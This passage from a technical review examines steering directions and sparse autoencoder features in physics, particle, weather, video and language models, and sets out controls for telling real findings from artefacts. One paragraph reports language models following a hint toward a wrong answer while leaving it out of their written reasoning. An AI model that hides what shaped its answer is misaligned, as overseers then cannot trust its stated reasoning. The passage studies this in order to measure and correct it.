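| Gliders | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0 |
| Spirals | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Maze | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.015 |
| Spots | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Worms | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| Bubbles | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.084 |

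The distance is $\sqrt{(\Delta f)^2+(\Delta k)^2}$, where $\Delta f$ and $\Delta k$ are the differences in the two rates. Spirals are the closest pattern to gliders, and the next closest is three times as far away. A disturbance unrelated to rotation might therefore also push Walrus from gliders to spirals. Steering spots or worms towards spirals would be a harder test.

### How strong the case for general concepts is

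Fear and colleagues conclude that their results are early evidence of general representations of physical principles. Several facts support this conclusion. The shear-flow direction was derived without data from the other systems, reversing the sign of the averaged direction usually reversed its effects, and the effects often appeared in sensible places. Unrelated correlations would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

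But a less specific property could also produce it. Flows with vortices change more from one frame to the next than laminar flows, so the vortex direction may partly represent how active a system is. More activity could mean earlier convection, more structure at shock fronts and a different chemical pattern. The speed direction's effects fit this idea because it made a vortex appear sooner in shear flow and created rotating structures in the gas. The team does not report the cosine between the vortex and speed directions, which would be a quick first check. A value near 1 would mean that the two directions are largely the same.

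It is hard to choose between these explanations by looking at images. When Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared Walrus's one-step predictions for shear flow with the true simulation, they could not see the error, but the predictions had systematically too little energy at intermediate spatial scales and too much at small ones. A steered image can likewise look plausible while violating the equations. The researchers who steered Hurricane Ida in GraphCast compared the altered wind with the altered pressure, and Walrus's outputs would allow similar checks.

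Fear and colleagues acknowledge that physical realism is an open problem and a limitation of their work. They argue that steering changes all fields in a self-consistent way and that its effects appear where physics would suggest. They add that "physically plausible" is hard to define when the aim is to introduce something that should not naturally be there. This point is reasonable for the chemical spirals but applies less to shear flow, where the equations are known and vortices occur naturally.

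### Sparse features in the middle of Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also examined Walrus's activations, without changing them. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features, 32 of them active at a time, on block 20, halfway through the network. To find features related to vortices, they used enstrophy, the total squared vorticity of the flow:

$$\mathcal{E}=\int\omega^2\,dx\,dy,\qquad \omega=\frac{\partial u_y}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial u_x}{\partial y}.$$

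The best feature's total activity had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation. When the researchers shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 99% of the correlations were below 0.30. But about 10% of all features, or roughly 2,250, exceeded that threshold, so the measure does little to single out important ones. The shuffled comparison is also too weak a test, because enstrophy in this unforced flow can only fall. Any feature that steadily fades will correlate with it, even if the feature has nothing to do with vortices.

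Some features were active in similar places in two simulations with different parameters, including one that marked the same kind of fluid layer in both. This agreement was clear at time step 15 but did not last, and a feature that seemed to follow a structure could change its pattern completely by a later step. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald could not tell whether Walrus, the autoencoder or their choice of a single model layer caused this. They advise caution about claims that such a model has learned physics.

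Their study does not contradict the steering results, because it tested different activations with a different method. A stable direction can exist in the last block even if an autoencoder does not isolate it in the middle. But the study also does not independently support a general concept of rotation. All five authors of *Physics Steering* belong to the collaboration that developed Walrus. No outside group seems to have repeated their experiments, and no revised version with random-direction controls seems to have appeared. Other groups could do this work, because Walrus and its data are public, and the instructions for the steering code, *walrus steering*, explain how to record activations, compute a direction from two sets of files and inject it.

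### Measurements that could settle the question

A repeat of the shear-flow experiment could distinguish the three explanations that Fear and colleagues offer for the new vortices. In an incompressible flow the velocity determines the pressure, up to a constant:

$$\nabla^2p=-\nabla\cdot(\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla\mathbf{u}).$$

A researcher can compute the right-hand side from one steered frame and compare it with the pressure that Walrus predicts. The second measurement is enstrophy. In the two-dimensional shear flow, the equations imply

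$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt}=-2\nu\int|\nabla\omega|^2\,dx\,dy\le0,$$

so a natural vortex does not add enstrophy. It gathers vorticity that was already present in the thin boundary between the layers. If the unsteered rollout falls from 100 to 90 units by frame 64 and the steered one rises to 120, the steering must have added vorticity.

| Explanation | Predicted pressure matches the velocity | Enstrophy during steering |
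|---|---|---|
| A small disturbance that then grows naturally | Yes | Stays near the unsteered level |
| Altered but consistent physics | Probably | May keep rising |
| A cosmetic change to the output | Probably not | May keep rising |

Walrus's errors would affect both measurements, because enstrophy gives great weight to the small scales, where the model predicts too much energy. The baseline therefore has to be the unsteered rollout. The researcher could also stop steering halfway and pass the altered state to the numerical solver that generated the training data. If the solver and Walrus then predicted the same evolution, this would be strong evidence that Walrus simulates the new vortex correctly.

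The diffusion direction allows an even more direct test. Multiplying the tracer equation by $s$ and averaging over the periodic domain gives

$$D=-\frac{1}{2\langle|\nabla s|^2\rangle}\,\frac{d\langle s^2\rangle}{dt}.$$

If $\langle s^2\rangle$ falls from 0.500 to 0.498 in one unit of time while $\langle|\nabla s|^2\rangle$ is 10, the effective diffusivity is $10^{-4}$. Successful steering should raise the effective diffusivity by an amount that depends smoothly on $\alpha$ and leave the velocity unchanged.

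In the chemical system, averaging the two equations and adding them removes both the reaction term and the spatial derivatives:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(\langle A\rangle+\langle B\rangle\bigr)=f\bigl(1-\langle A\rangle\bigr)-(f+k)\langle B\rangle.$$

For average concentrations of 0.6 and 0.1, their sum should fall by 0.0012 per second at the glider rates and rise by 0.0003 per second at the spiral rates. Fitting $f$ and $k$ to a steered rollout would therefore show whether steering had moved Walrus into the neighbouring chemical regime. If no pair of rates fitted, the spirals would probably resemble that regime only in appearance.

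To show that the vortex direction is special, researchers would need to repeat these measurements with other directions. As a control, they could divide the same 28 files at random into groups of 18 and 10, compute a direction in the same way, and scale it to change the output by the same average amount. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses a similar idea in language models, comparing labelled directions with ones constructed in the same way but with randomised signs. Controls are also practical for physics networks. *PhysSAE* (Nandita N., 2026) tested features of small networks trained to satisfy six families of differential equations. Removing the features that best matched physical quantities had more localised effects than removing matched random features, at least for quantities with a clear spatial structure.

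If directions computed from many random divisions of the files also turned gliders into spirals, the transfer to chemistry would be no evidence of a concept of rotation. The case for such a concept would be much stronger if only the vortex direction did this and it also steered spots and worms towards spirals. A low physical residual could not replace this comparison. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) argues that a network can satisfy an equation numerically while its hidden layers correspond little to the causal structure of the system. *LAWFUL* (2026) therefore proposes combining a score for physical consistency with a test of causes inside the network.

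## How far steering carries over between domains, models and inputs

The claim that steering transfers can mean three things. Method transfer means that a technique from language models also works on a scientific model, with a new direction computed for that model. System transfer means that a direction found in one physical system or network also works in another. Input transfer means that a direction also works on inputs not used to compute it, such as slides from a new hospital. Method transfer implies little about the other two. If a technique finds the direction $(2,0)$ in one network and $(0,3)$ in another, the technique has transferred, but each vector may not work in the other network.

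Researchers have shown method transfer in several fields, in one case with strong controls. The evidence for system transfer in scientific models comes mostly from Walrus. Most tests of input transfer used data similar to the original.

### Moving the mass of the Z boson

ShellFlow is a small network, with about 3 million weights, that generates particle collisions like those at the Large Hadron Collider. It learned from about 800 million real collisions recorded by the ATLAS detector. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, steered the mass of one particle in its output. The Z boson decays almost at once, sometimes into two muons, and physicists recognise it by the invariant mass of the pair,

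$$m^2\approx2\,(E_+E_--\mathbf{p}_+\cdot\mathbf{p}_-),$$

where $E$ is the energy of a muon and $\mathbf{p}$ its momentum. Two muons that fly apart in opposite directions with 45.6 GeV each give $m=91.2$ GeV, the mass of the Z. Over many collisions the Z appears as a peak at that value, and two lighter particles, the J/ψ and the Υ, give peaks at 3.1 and 9.5 GeV. The outcome of steering is therefore a number that anyone can measure in the generated data.

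The standard recipes did not carry over. Directions from the difference of mean activations and from a linear probe changed the generated masses, but not in a way the team could interpret physically. The team then computed a gradient for each muon pair, which records how the pair's final mass responds to small changes in the activations. With $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ as the gradient scaled to length 1, they chose the direction $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ that maximises

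$$\frac{R_Z}{R_Z+R_{\text{other}}},\qquad R=\text{average of }(\boldsymbol{\xi}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{g}})^2.$$

Suppose every Z pair has the gradient $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and every other pair has $(0,1)$. Steering along $(0.8,\,0.6)$ gives $R_Z=1$ and $R_{\text{other}}=0.36$, a ratio of 0.74. Steering along $(1,0)$ moves the Z pairs less, with $R_Z=0.64$, but does not move the others, so the ratio is 1. ShellFlow builds each collision in 200 steps, and the team computed a separate direction for each step. The early and late directions are perpendicular, so a single fixed vector would not have worked even within one run.

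As the steering strength increased from −3 to 3, the fitted mass of the Z rose from 62 to 131 GeV. Based on the gradients, each unit of strength was predicted to multiply the mass by $e^{0.122}\approx1.13$, and the results stayed within 5% of that prediction. At strengths between −1 and 1, the number of pairs in each mass bin below 60 GeV changed by less than 4% on average. The test used a million pairs that had not been used to compute the gradients, so it also shows that steering carries over to new inputs, though only to inputs of the same kind.

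Random vectors of the same length left the Z peak between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the rest of the spectrum more than the Z direction did. When the team applied the same method to a mass range that contains no particle, it still produced a working direction, about half as strong. Moving the pairs in a chosen mass range therefore doesn't require a representation of a particle. Ablation gives better evidence of such a representation. Removing the Z direction made the peak about 18% broader, compared with 1% to 4% for random directions, while removing the direction for the empty range had no effect. But the peak survived, so ShellFlow must produce most of it in some other way.

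The steered collisions are not fully correct either. A pure change of mass would widen the peak by the same factor as the mass, but the peak widened more. Part of ShellFlow's training also rewarded it for reproducing invariant masses, which may have made mass easier to steer than a property it was not trained to reproduce.

Urquía-Calderón and colleagues repeated the procedure on two related networks, computing new vectors for each. One had the same basic architecture but less training data, and it behaved similarly. The other, ShellGATr, had a different architecture and needed stronger steering. For the same shift in the Z, ShellGATr's spectrum below 60 GeV changed three times as much. Steering also failed to move its Z below about 75 GeV at any strength the team tried.

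### Timing in a fluid and direction in a video

In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied a network that predicts the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break away at regular intervals. Such a network can predict the right vortices at slightly wrong times, and the delay can grow. To correct the timing, they looked for pairs of sparse features that oscillate at the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. If a pair has the values $(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta)$, rotating it by an angle $\phi$ gives $(\cos(\theta+\phi),\,\sin(\theta+\phi))$, the same oscillation at a later point in its cycle. Multiplying both values by 1.5 would strengthen the oscillation without correcting its timing.

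The rotation reduced the mean squared error by 26.1% with sparse features, 16.0% with principal components and 4.1% with the raw embeddings. Fixed edits, such as scaling a feature or adding a constant, had no effect or did serious damage. Scaling had worked on Hurricane Ida in GraphCast, probably because a storm's intensity depends on amplitude, unlike the delay of a vortex.

Hu and colleagues compared the corrected flow with the network's own forecast, shifted by a fixed number of frames, rather than with observations. A user could therefore remove the whole error by reading the forecast a few frames earlier or later. The experiment is a fair comparison of three representations, but it does not show whether steering would help with the irregular delays of a real flow.

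Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, steered three general-purpose video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, and examined them with simulated balls whose motion was known exactly. They trained a probe to detect which way a ball was rolling and used the probe's weights as the steering direction. They then steered towards the right during the first quarter of the generation, using 52 starting points from which the unsteered model made the ball roll left. They used an automatic tracker to judge the result.

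| Model | Rolls right after steering | Rolls right after a text prompt | Rolls right after the reversed push | Still rolls left after the reversed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

In Open-Sora, the tracker could no longer assign two-thirds of the clips to either direction after the steering vector was reversed, even though the ball was already rolling left and the reversed vector should have changed nothing. Steering evidently disrupts the video as well as turning the ball. The team did not test a random vector of the same length, which would show how many balls turn right through disruption alone. Some of the percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 52, so the denominators may have varied.

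The directions that worked had a separate vector for each position in the video. A single averaged vector had no effect at low strength, and at high strength it ruined the clip before the ball turned. In Walrus, however, the averaged direction gave more natural results. Kneifl and colleagues suggest that averaging loses the signal because the ball occupies only a few positions. They could also estimate gravity from the activations, with an $R^2$ between 0.61 and 0.92 depending on the model, but report that properties other than direction are still hard to steer.

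An earlier video study looks more successful than it was. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe on layer 5 of VideoMAE, a network that encodes videos, to tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones. It was right for 70% of videos. Adding the probe's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ to the activations then made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made every video possible. But the same probe scored the result, and

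$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Bigl(\mathbf{h}+\alpha\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}\Bigr)+b=(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)+\alpha\,\|\mathbf{w}\|,$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ must produce any answer the researcher wants. Alam also found no effect from edits at layers 6 to 11 and took this as a sign that layer 5 is special. The network computes layer 5 before those layers, so no edit there could have changed the score. A separate classifier on the final layer would have made this a real test.

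### Which claim each experiment tests

The table sorts these experiments and the most relevant earlier ones. Some appear twice because they test more than one claim.

| Claim | Experiment | Outcome measure | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method transfer | Z boson in ShellFlow (Urquía-Calderón and colleagues) | Fitted mass of the Z | Random vectors, a mass range without a particle, ablation |
| Method transfer | Flow behind a cylinder (Hu and colleagues) | Error against a shifted forecast | Two other representations, fixed edits |
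| Method transfer | Rolling ball (Kneifl and colleagues) | Tracked motion | Reversed push, text prompt |
| Method transfer | Possible and impossible scenes (Alam) | The probe that supplied the vector | Edits at other layers |
| Method transfer | Hurricane Ida in GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Wind, pressure and physical balances | Opposite sign |
| System transfer | Vortex direction in Walrus (Fear and colleagues) | Inspection of images | Opposite sign |
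| Input transfer | Z boson in ShellFlow (Urquía-Calderón and colleagues) | Fitted mass in new collisions | Random vectors |
| Input transfer | Scanner features in pathology (Witte and colleagues) | Relapse prediction on four unseen protocols | Random removal, for the geometry only |
| Input transfer, reading only | Rolling and colliding balls (Kneifl and colleagues) | Probe accuracy in changed scenes | Probes trained in the new scene |

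The last row concerns probes, not steering, but it shows in the most detail what happens to a direction when the input changes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the floor, exchanged the ball for a can, moved the camera or added more balls. The unchanged probes seemed to fail, with a median $R^2$ of 0.16 and negative values in 26 of 57 tests, but their predictions had a median correlation of 0.90 with the true values. Correlation can be high even when $R^2$ is low. For example, if the true speeds are 1, 2 and 3 and a probe predicts 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect but $R^2$ is −149.

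The team then corrected only the scale and offset of each probe, using ten videos from the new scene. The median $R^2$ rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scene. For Open-Sora it was only 0.30, compared with 0.84 in the original scene, so good performance on familiar inputs did not reliably predict transfer.

If steering directions behave like these probes, a direction could remain valid at a new hospital but need a different strength, which users would have to set with some local cases. Transfer also depends on which positions are used. Probes that averaged over the whole frame, not just the object, kept a median $R^2$ of 0.77 when the can replaced the ball but fell to 0.03 when the floor changed. Most of what they averaged was floor. An embedding of a tissue tile similarly includes the laboratory's stain.

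### When directions fail in language models

Language-model researchers have tested transfer more systematically, by computing a steering vector in each of several settings and trying it in all the others. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer in three models, using exam questions with a hint that points to a wrong answer. Models often follow such a hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The researchers steered the models towards mentioning the hint, and varied both the type of hint and the set of questions.

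Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one set of questions, 10 on another and 6 on the third. The size of the increase depended mainly on which question set the vector was applied to and hardly on which set it came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from two question sets had almost no effect on those sets but did work on the third. A vector that fails on the question set it came from may therefore still work on another, and the size of its effect on its own set is a poor guide to its effect on others.

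One vector in this study transferred well even though it pointed in a different direction from the vectors for the other question sets. It acted at an earlier layer, however, which makes the comparison of directions less meaningful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a similar finding, in which vectors built from seven types of prompt differed in direction but performed about equally well. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect without representing the same internal concept.

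Braun also looked for ways to predict, before steering, whether it would be reliable. Across 36 datasets of behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences that were averaged to get the steering direction pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences $(1,\,0.2)$ and $(1,\,-0.2)$ have the average $(1,0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. The differences $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ have the same average but a cosine similarity of only 0.32, so the average describes neither of them well. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering direction. Both checks need only the activations already collected, so they would work equally well for models of microscope slides or storms.

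Whether steering works can depend on the layer where it is applied. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens, which Basu and colleagues had applied to triage, to measure how often an intermediate activation yields the correct next word. In five models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. At layer 15 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network could recover several kinds of fact that the logit lens could not. Steering had little or no effect in the middle of the model but worked near the end.

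The measure on one model also predicted which concepts could be steered in another, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Billa did not move any vectors between models, so the result shows only that the predictions transfer. It is also limited to single-word answers, and in a more varied set of tasks the correlation was only 0.18, which is compatible with no relation. A weather or fluid model has no vocabulary, but a researcher could similarly apply its decoder to earlier layers to see at which layer a storm or a vortex becomes visible.

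Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, show most clearly how a vector can pick up the format of the examples it is computed from. They computed function vectors, which come from the attention heads with the largest effect on the answer, for the relation "opposite of". They used English questions for one vector, French questions for another and multiple-choice questions for a third, then added each vector to a prompt in which Llama 3.1 70B continued from the word "salty". The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector raised the probability of French words instead, and the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

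The team also built a second kind of vector, called a concept vector, from attention heads that respond similarly to the same relation in every format. Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. The heads used for the two kinds of vector barely overlapped. In the team's other tests, concept vectors transferred more consistently than the first kind but gave smaller gains when the formats matched.

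In medical images, the scanner or the portable X-ray machine could be a confounder, like the multiple-choice format. A researcher could use the same method to select parts of a pathology model that group tissue by diagnosis across several hospitals, accepting a weaker effect at each one. Selecting for consistency would not help if all the hospitals shared a confounder.

### Transfer without a shared concept

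A steering direction may work in a second system because the model uses one concept for both, but several more mundane explanations predict the same result.

| Explanation | How it produces transfer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The second system changes after almost any disturbance | Random directions that change the output by the same amount |
| Texture | The direction adds fine detail or sharp edges everywhere | A direction from fields with the same texture but no vortices |
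| Scale | The direction makes every change larger or faster | A direction from strong and weak versions of one flow |
| Output statistics | The edit shifts the average or spread of the output | The same shift, applied directly to the output |
| Format | Both systems share a simulator, resolution or file layout | Data on the second system from another source |

To control for texture, a researcher can split a field into waves and shuffle their positions, which keeps the amount of detail at every size but destroys the vortices. If a direction computed from the shuffled fields also changed the chemical patterns in Walrus, rotation would not be needed to explain the effect.

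Removing the part of a vortex direction that reflects how fast a field changes would test whether that part explains the direction's effect in other domains. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures this speed and the second measures rotation. Flows with vortices average $(3,2)$ and smooth flows average $(1,0)$, so the vortex direction is their difference, $(2,2)$. In a chemical system where only the first coordinate affects the output, adding $(2,2)$ still changes the pattern, but adding the corrected direction, $(0,2)$, does not. If the corrected direction had still changed the pattern, the case for a shared concept of rotation would be stronger. Fear and colleagues could run this test on Walrus with vectors they have already computed, including a speed direction.

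The Z boson study illustrates the control for output statistics. Multiplying every muon's energy by 1.1 would also move the Z from 91 to 100 GeV without changing the network's activations, but it would move the J/ψ from 3.1 to 3.4 GeV as well. The steering vector barely moved the J/ψ, so it did more than rescale the output.

The J/ψ vector gave a less clear result because it also moved the ψ(2S), a heavier relative at about 3.7 GeV, although the team had included it among the pairs the vector should leave alone. Both particles consist of a charm quark and its antiquark, so the network may represent them together. They are also close in mass, so the vector may instead represent that part of the spectrum. Steering a mass range next to the J/ψ that contains no particle could help distinguish these explanations.

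### Tests across hospitals and between models

None of the experiments in the table moved a steering direction between hospitals or between independently trained networks. Witte and colleagues came closest to testing across instruments, but all their protocols came from one archive.

A test between hospitals could follow the grid of Nguyen and colleagues. A researcher would compute a steering direction at hospital A, apply it at hospital B, and compare it with B's own direction and with random ones. If B's own direction corrected 20 of 50 errors, A's corrected 14 and random directions corrected 4, then A's direction would have kept $(14-4)/(20-4)$, or about 63%, of the improvement that B's own direction achieved over random ones. The test should also count the correct answers that steering made wrong, since these can cancel much of the benefit, as they did in the triage study.

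Moving a steering vector between independently trained networks is harder because their coordinates have no common meaning. Swapping two coordinates throughout a network, along with the weights attached to them, leaves every output the same but turns the direction $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. Two networks of the same design can differ in this way if they start training from different random weights. A researcher would first have to fit a map between the two networks' activations on the same inputs, then apply it to the vector. A map fitted to mismatched inputs would be a useful control, since it should not transfer the vector's effect.

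Steering seems more likely to carry over between successive versions of one model. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights and often changes them only slightly, so the coordinates can keep their meaning. In *PSF-Med*, a general Gemma dictionary fit MedGemma closely, which supports this. A hospital that updates its model would still have to recheck both the steering direction and its strength.

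## Controls that separate a real finding from an artefact

A dictionary of thousands of sparse features will contain some that match almost any concept by chance. On several common metrics, a fully trained SAE also scores barely higher than one made partly of random numbers. Most of this evidence comes from language models, but chance matches and weak scores are just as possible in models of tissue, cells and storms. Better training and labelling have answered some of the criticism, but a sparse feature is still best treated as a hypothesis. Seven controls can each rule out one way it could be wrong.

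### Chance matches in a large dictionary

Suppose an SAE has 32,000 features and none of them carries any information about whether a slide contains a tumour. A researcher who tests each feature at the usual 5% level will still find about 1,600 significant ones. On 100 slides, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.4 if the features are independent, which can look impressive. Retesting the 1,600 on new slides would leave about 80. If the researcher instead picks one feature and tests only that one on new slides, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck.

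A stricter approach divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0000016. This makes even one false match unlikely but also rejects many weak real ones. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits the expected share of false matches among the selected features instead. The method gives each feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the answer. A regression receives both, with weights $\beta_j$ for the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ for its copy, and the feature's score is

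$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|.$$

A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones lie above $t$, and the method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

Enkhbayar applied this method with $q=0.1$ to the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 features. At most 11 features can therefore have scored below the negative threshold, since $(1+11)/129$ is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

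Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations. This goes too far, because two features with the same information share the regression weight, so both can miss the threshold. The guarantee also requires knowing the distribution of the features, which Enkhbayar approximated with a normal distribution, although sparse features are often exactly zero.

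### Random directions and untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether common scores distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE they trained explained 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The TopK type, which researchers used on GraphCast, Walrus and Geneformer, recovered 43%. This bias towards common patterns matters in science, where the interesting event is often a rare disease or an exceptional storm.

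The team then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B and restricted what some of them could learn. One variant had fixed random dictionary directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, called soft-frozen, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones in how well labels predicted the features' activity (0.87 against 0.90), in classification from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

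Most of these close matches come from the soft-frozen variant, whose directions are far from random. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a random direction and $\mathbf{c}$ is a concept's direction perpendicular to it, the vector $0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{c}$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $\mathbf{r}$, which satisfies the constraint, and a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully random directions, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6.

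In classification from a single feature, however, the SAE with fully random directions scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance. They present their work as a criticism of the scores, not an overall judgement of SAEs.

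Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A second language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the team tested how well the labels identified the tokens that activated each feature. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when the team gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

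A likely reason is that text is already sparse, because each word is rare, and a random network passes on much of this structure. Features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores did not measure that range.

Tests of specific concepts distinguish trained from untrained networks in some scientific models, such as BiomedParse and ESM-2. However, even an untrained GraphCast produced features with daily and seasonal cycles.

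A random baseline can also change the interpretation of a result. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings from AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for each 10-metre pixel. They compared the raw dimensions and the SAE features with 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. The median raw dimension matched 12 groups, while 88% of SAE features matched at most one. This is weak evidence that each feature represents a single concept, because an SAE with fixed random directions had the same property and most of the trained SAE's features matched no group. Training did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variance unexplained as in the random SAE.

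### Different features from repeat trainings

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initialisation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in initialisation and matched each feature in one with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times the size. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

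Many of the unshared features had good labels, so an interpretable feature is not necessarily reproducible. TopK SAEs were less stable than older SAEs with a different sparsity penalty, although TopK recovered the most directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

Two SAEs can capture the same information even when their features overlap little. Suppose one SAE learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns $(2,2,-1)/3$, $(2,-1,2)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$. Both sets span the same space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.67, so none of the features count as shared. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that much of the instability is of this kind, with unstable features clustering in small subspaces that do recur. In such cases, it is safer to study the subspace than any single feature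 in it.

Ghosh and colleagues also show that SAEs need far more training data to learn stable features than to reconstruct activations well. They compared SAEs trained on fewer activations of Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million, reconstruction was only modestly worse, but just 2% of features matched the reference under a strict criterion. With 50 million, 29% matched. Basu and colleagues trained their triage SAE on about an eightieth of the smallest amount Ghosh and colleagues tested, so its individual features were probably unstable.

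### Sparse features against linear probes

If the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) correspond to concepts, a classifier, or probe, built on a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than one built on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from five conventional methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With SAE probes available, they picked one for 14 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

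Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when the team reduced the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. With mislabelled training data, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the raw activations. They also often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, such as text in another language. This last result is discouraging for medicine, where a new hospital creates a similar shift, although the team tested such shifts on only eight datasets.

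Later results depend heavily on the baseline. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes a study in which sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers beat a baseline that used only the last token's activation. However, when Kantamneni and colleagues let both the SAE probe and the conventional probe use information from all tokens, the SAE's apparent advantage shrank. The survey also reports a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in. Steering with a difference of mean activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to sparse features scored 42.3. The best settings used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

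### Better training and better labels

The standard training objective leaves room for many dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, narrowed the choice by adding a penalty on the SAE's weights:

$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2+\lambda\bigl(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|^2\bigr).$$

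In Pythia-70M, the share of live features found in all three training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features live, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with a smaller dictionary would learn similar features, but they did not test this.

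The reported steering success rate was 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. Both rates include only features with a usable label. All 300 features sampled without the penalty had one, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did. If steering with the 115 unlabelled features counts as a failure, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0% (72 of 900 trials), and chance could explain the difference from 6.3%.

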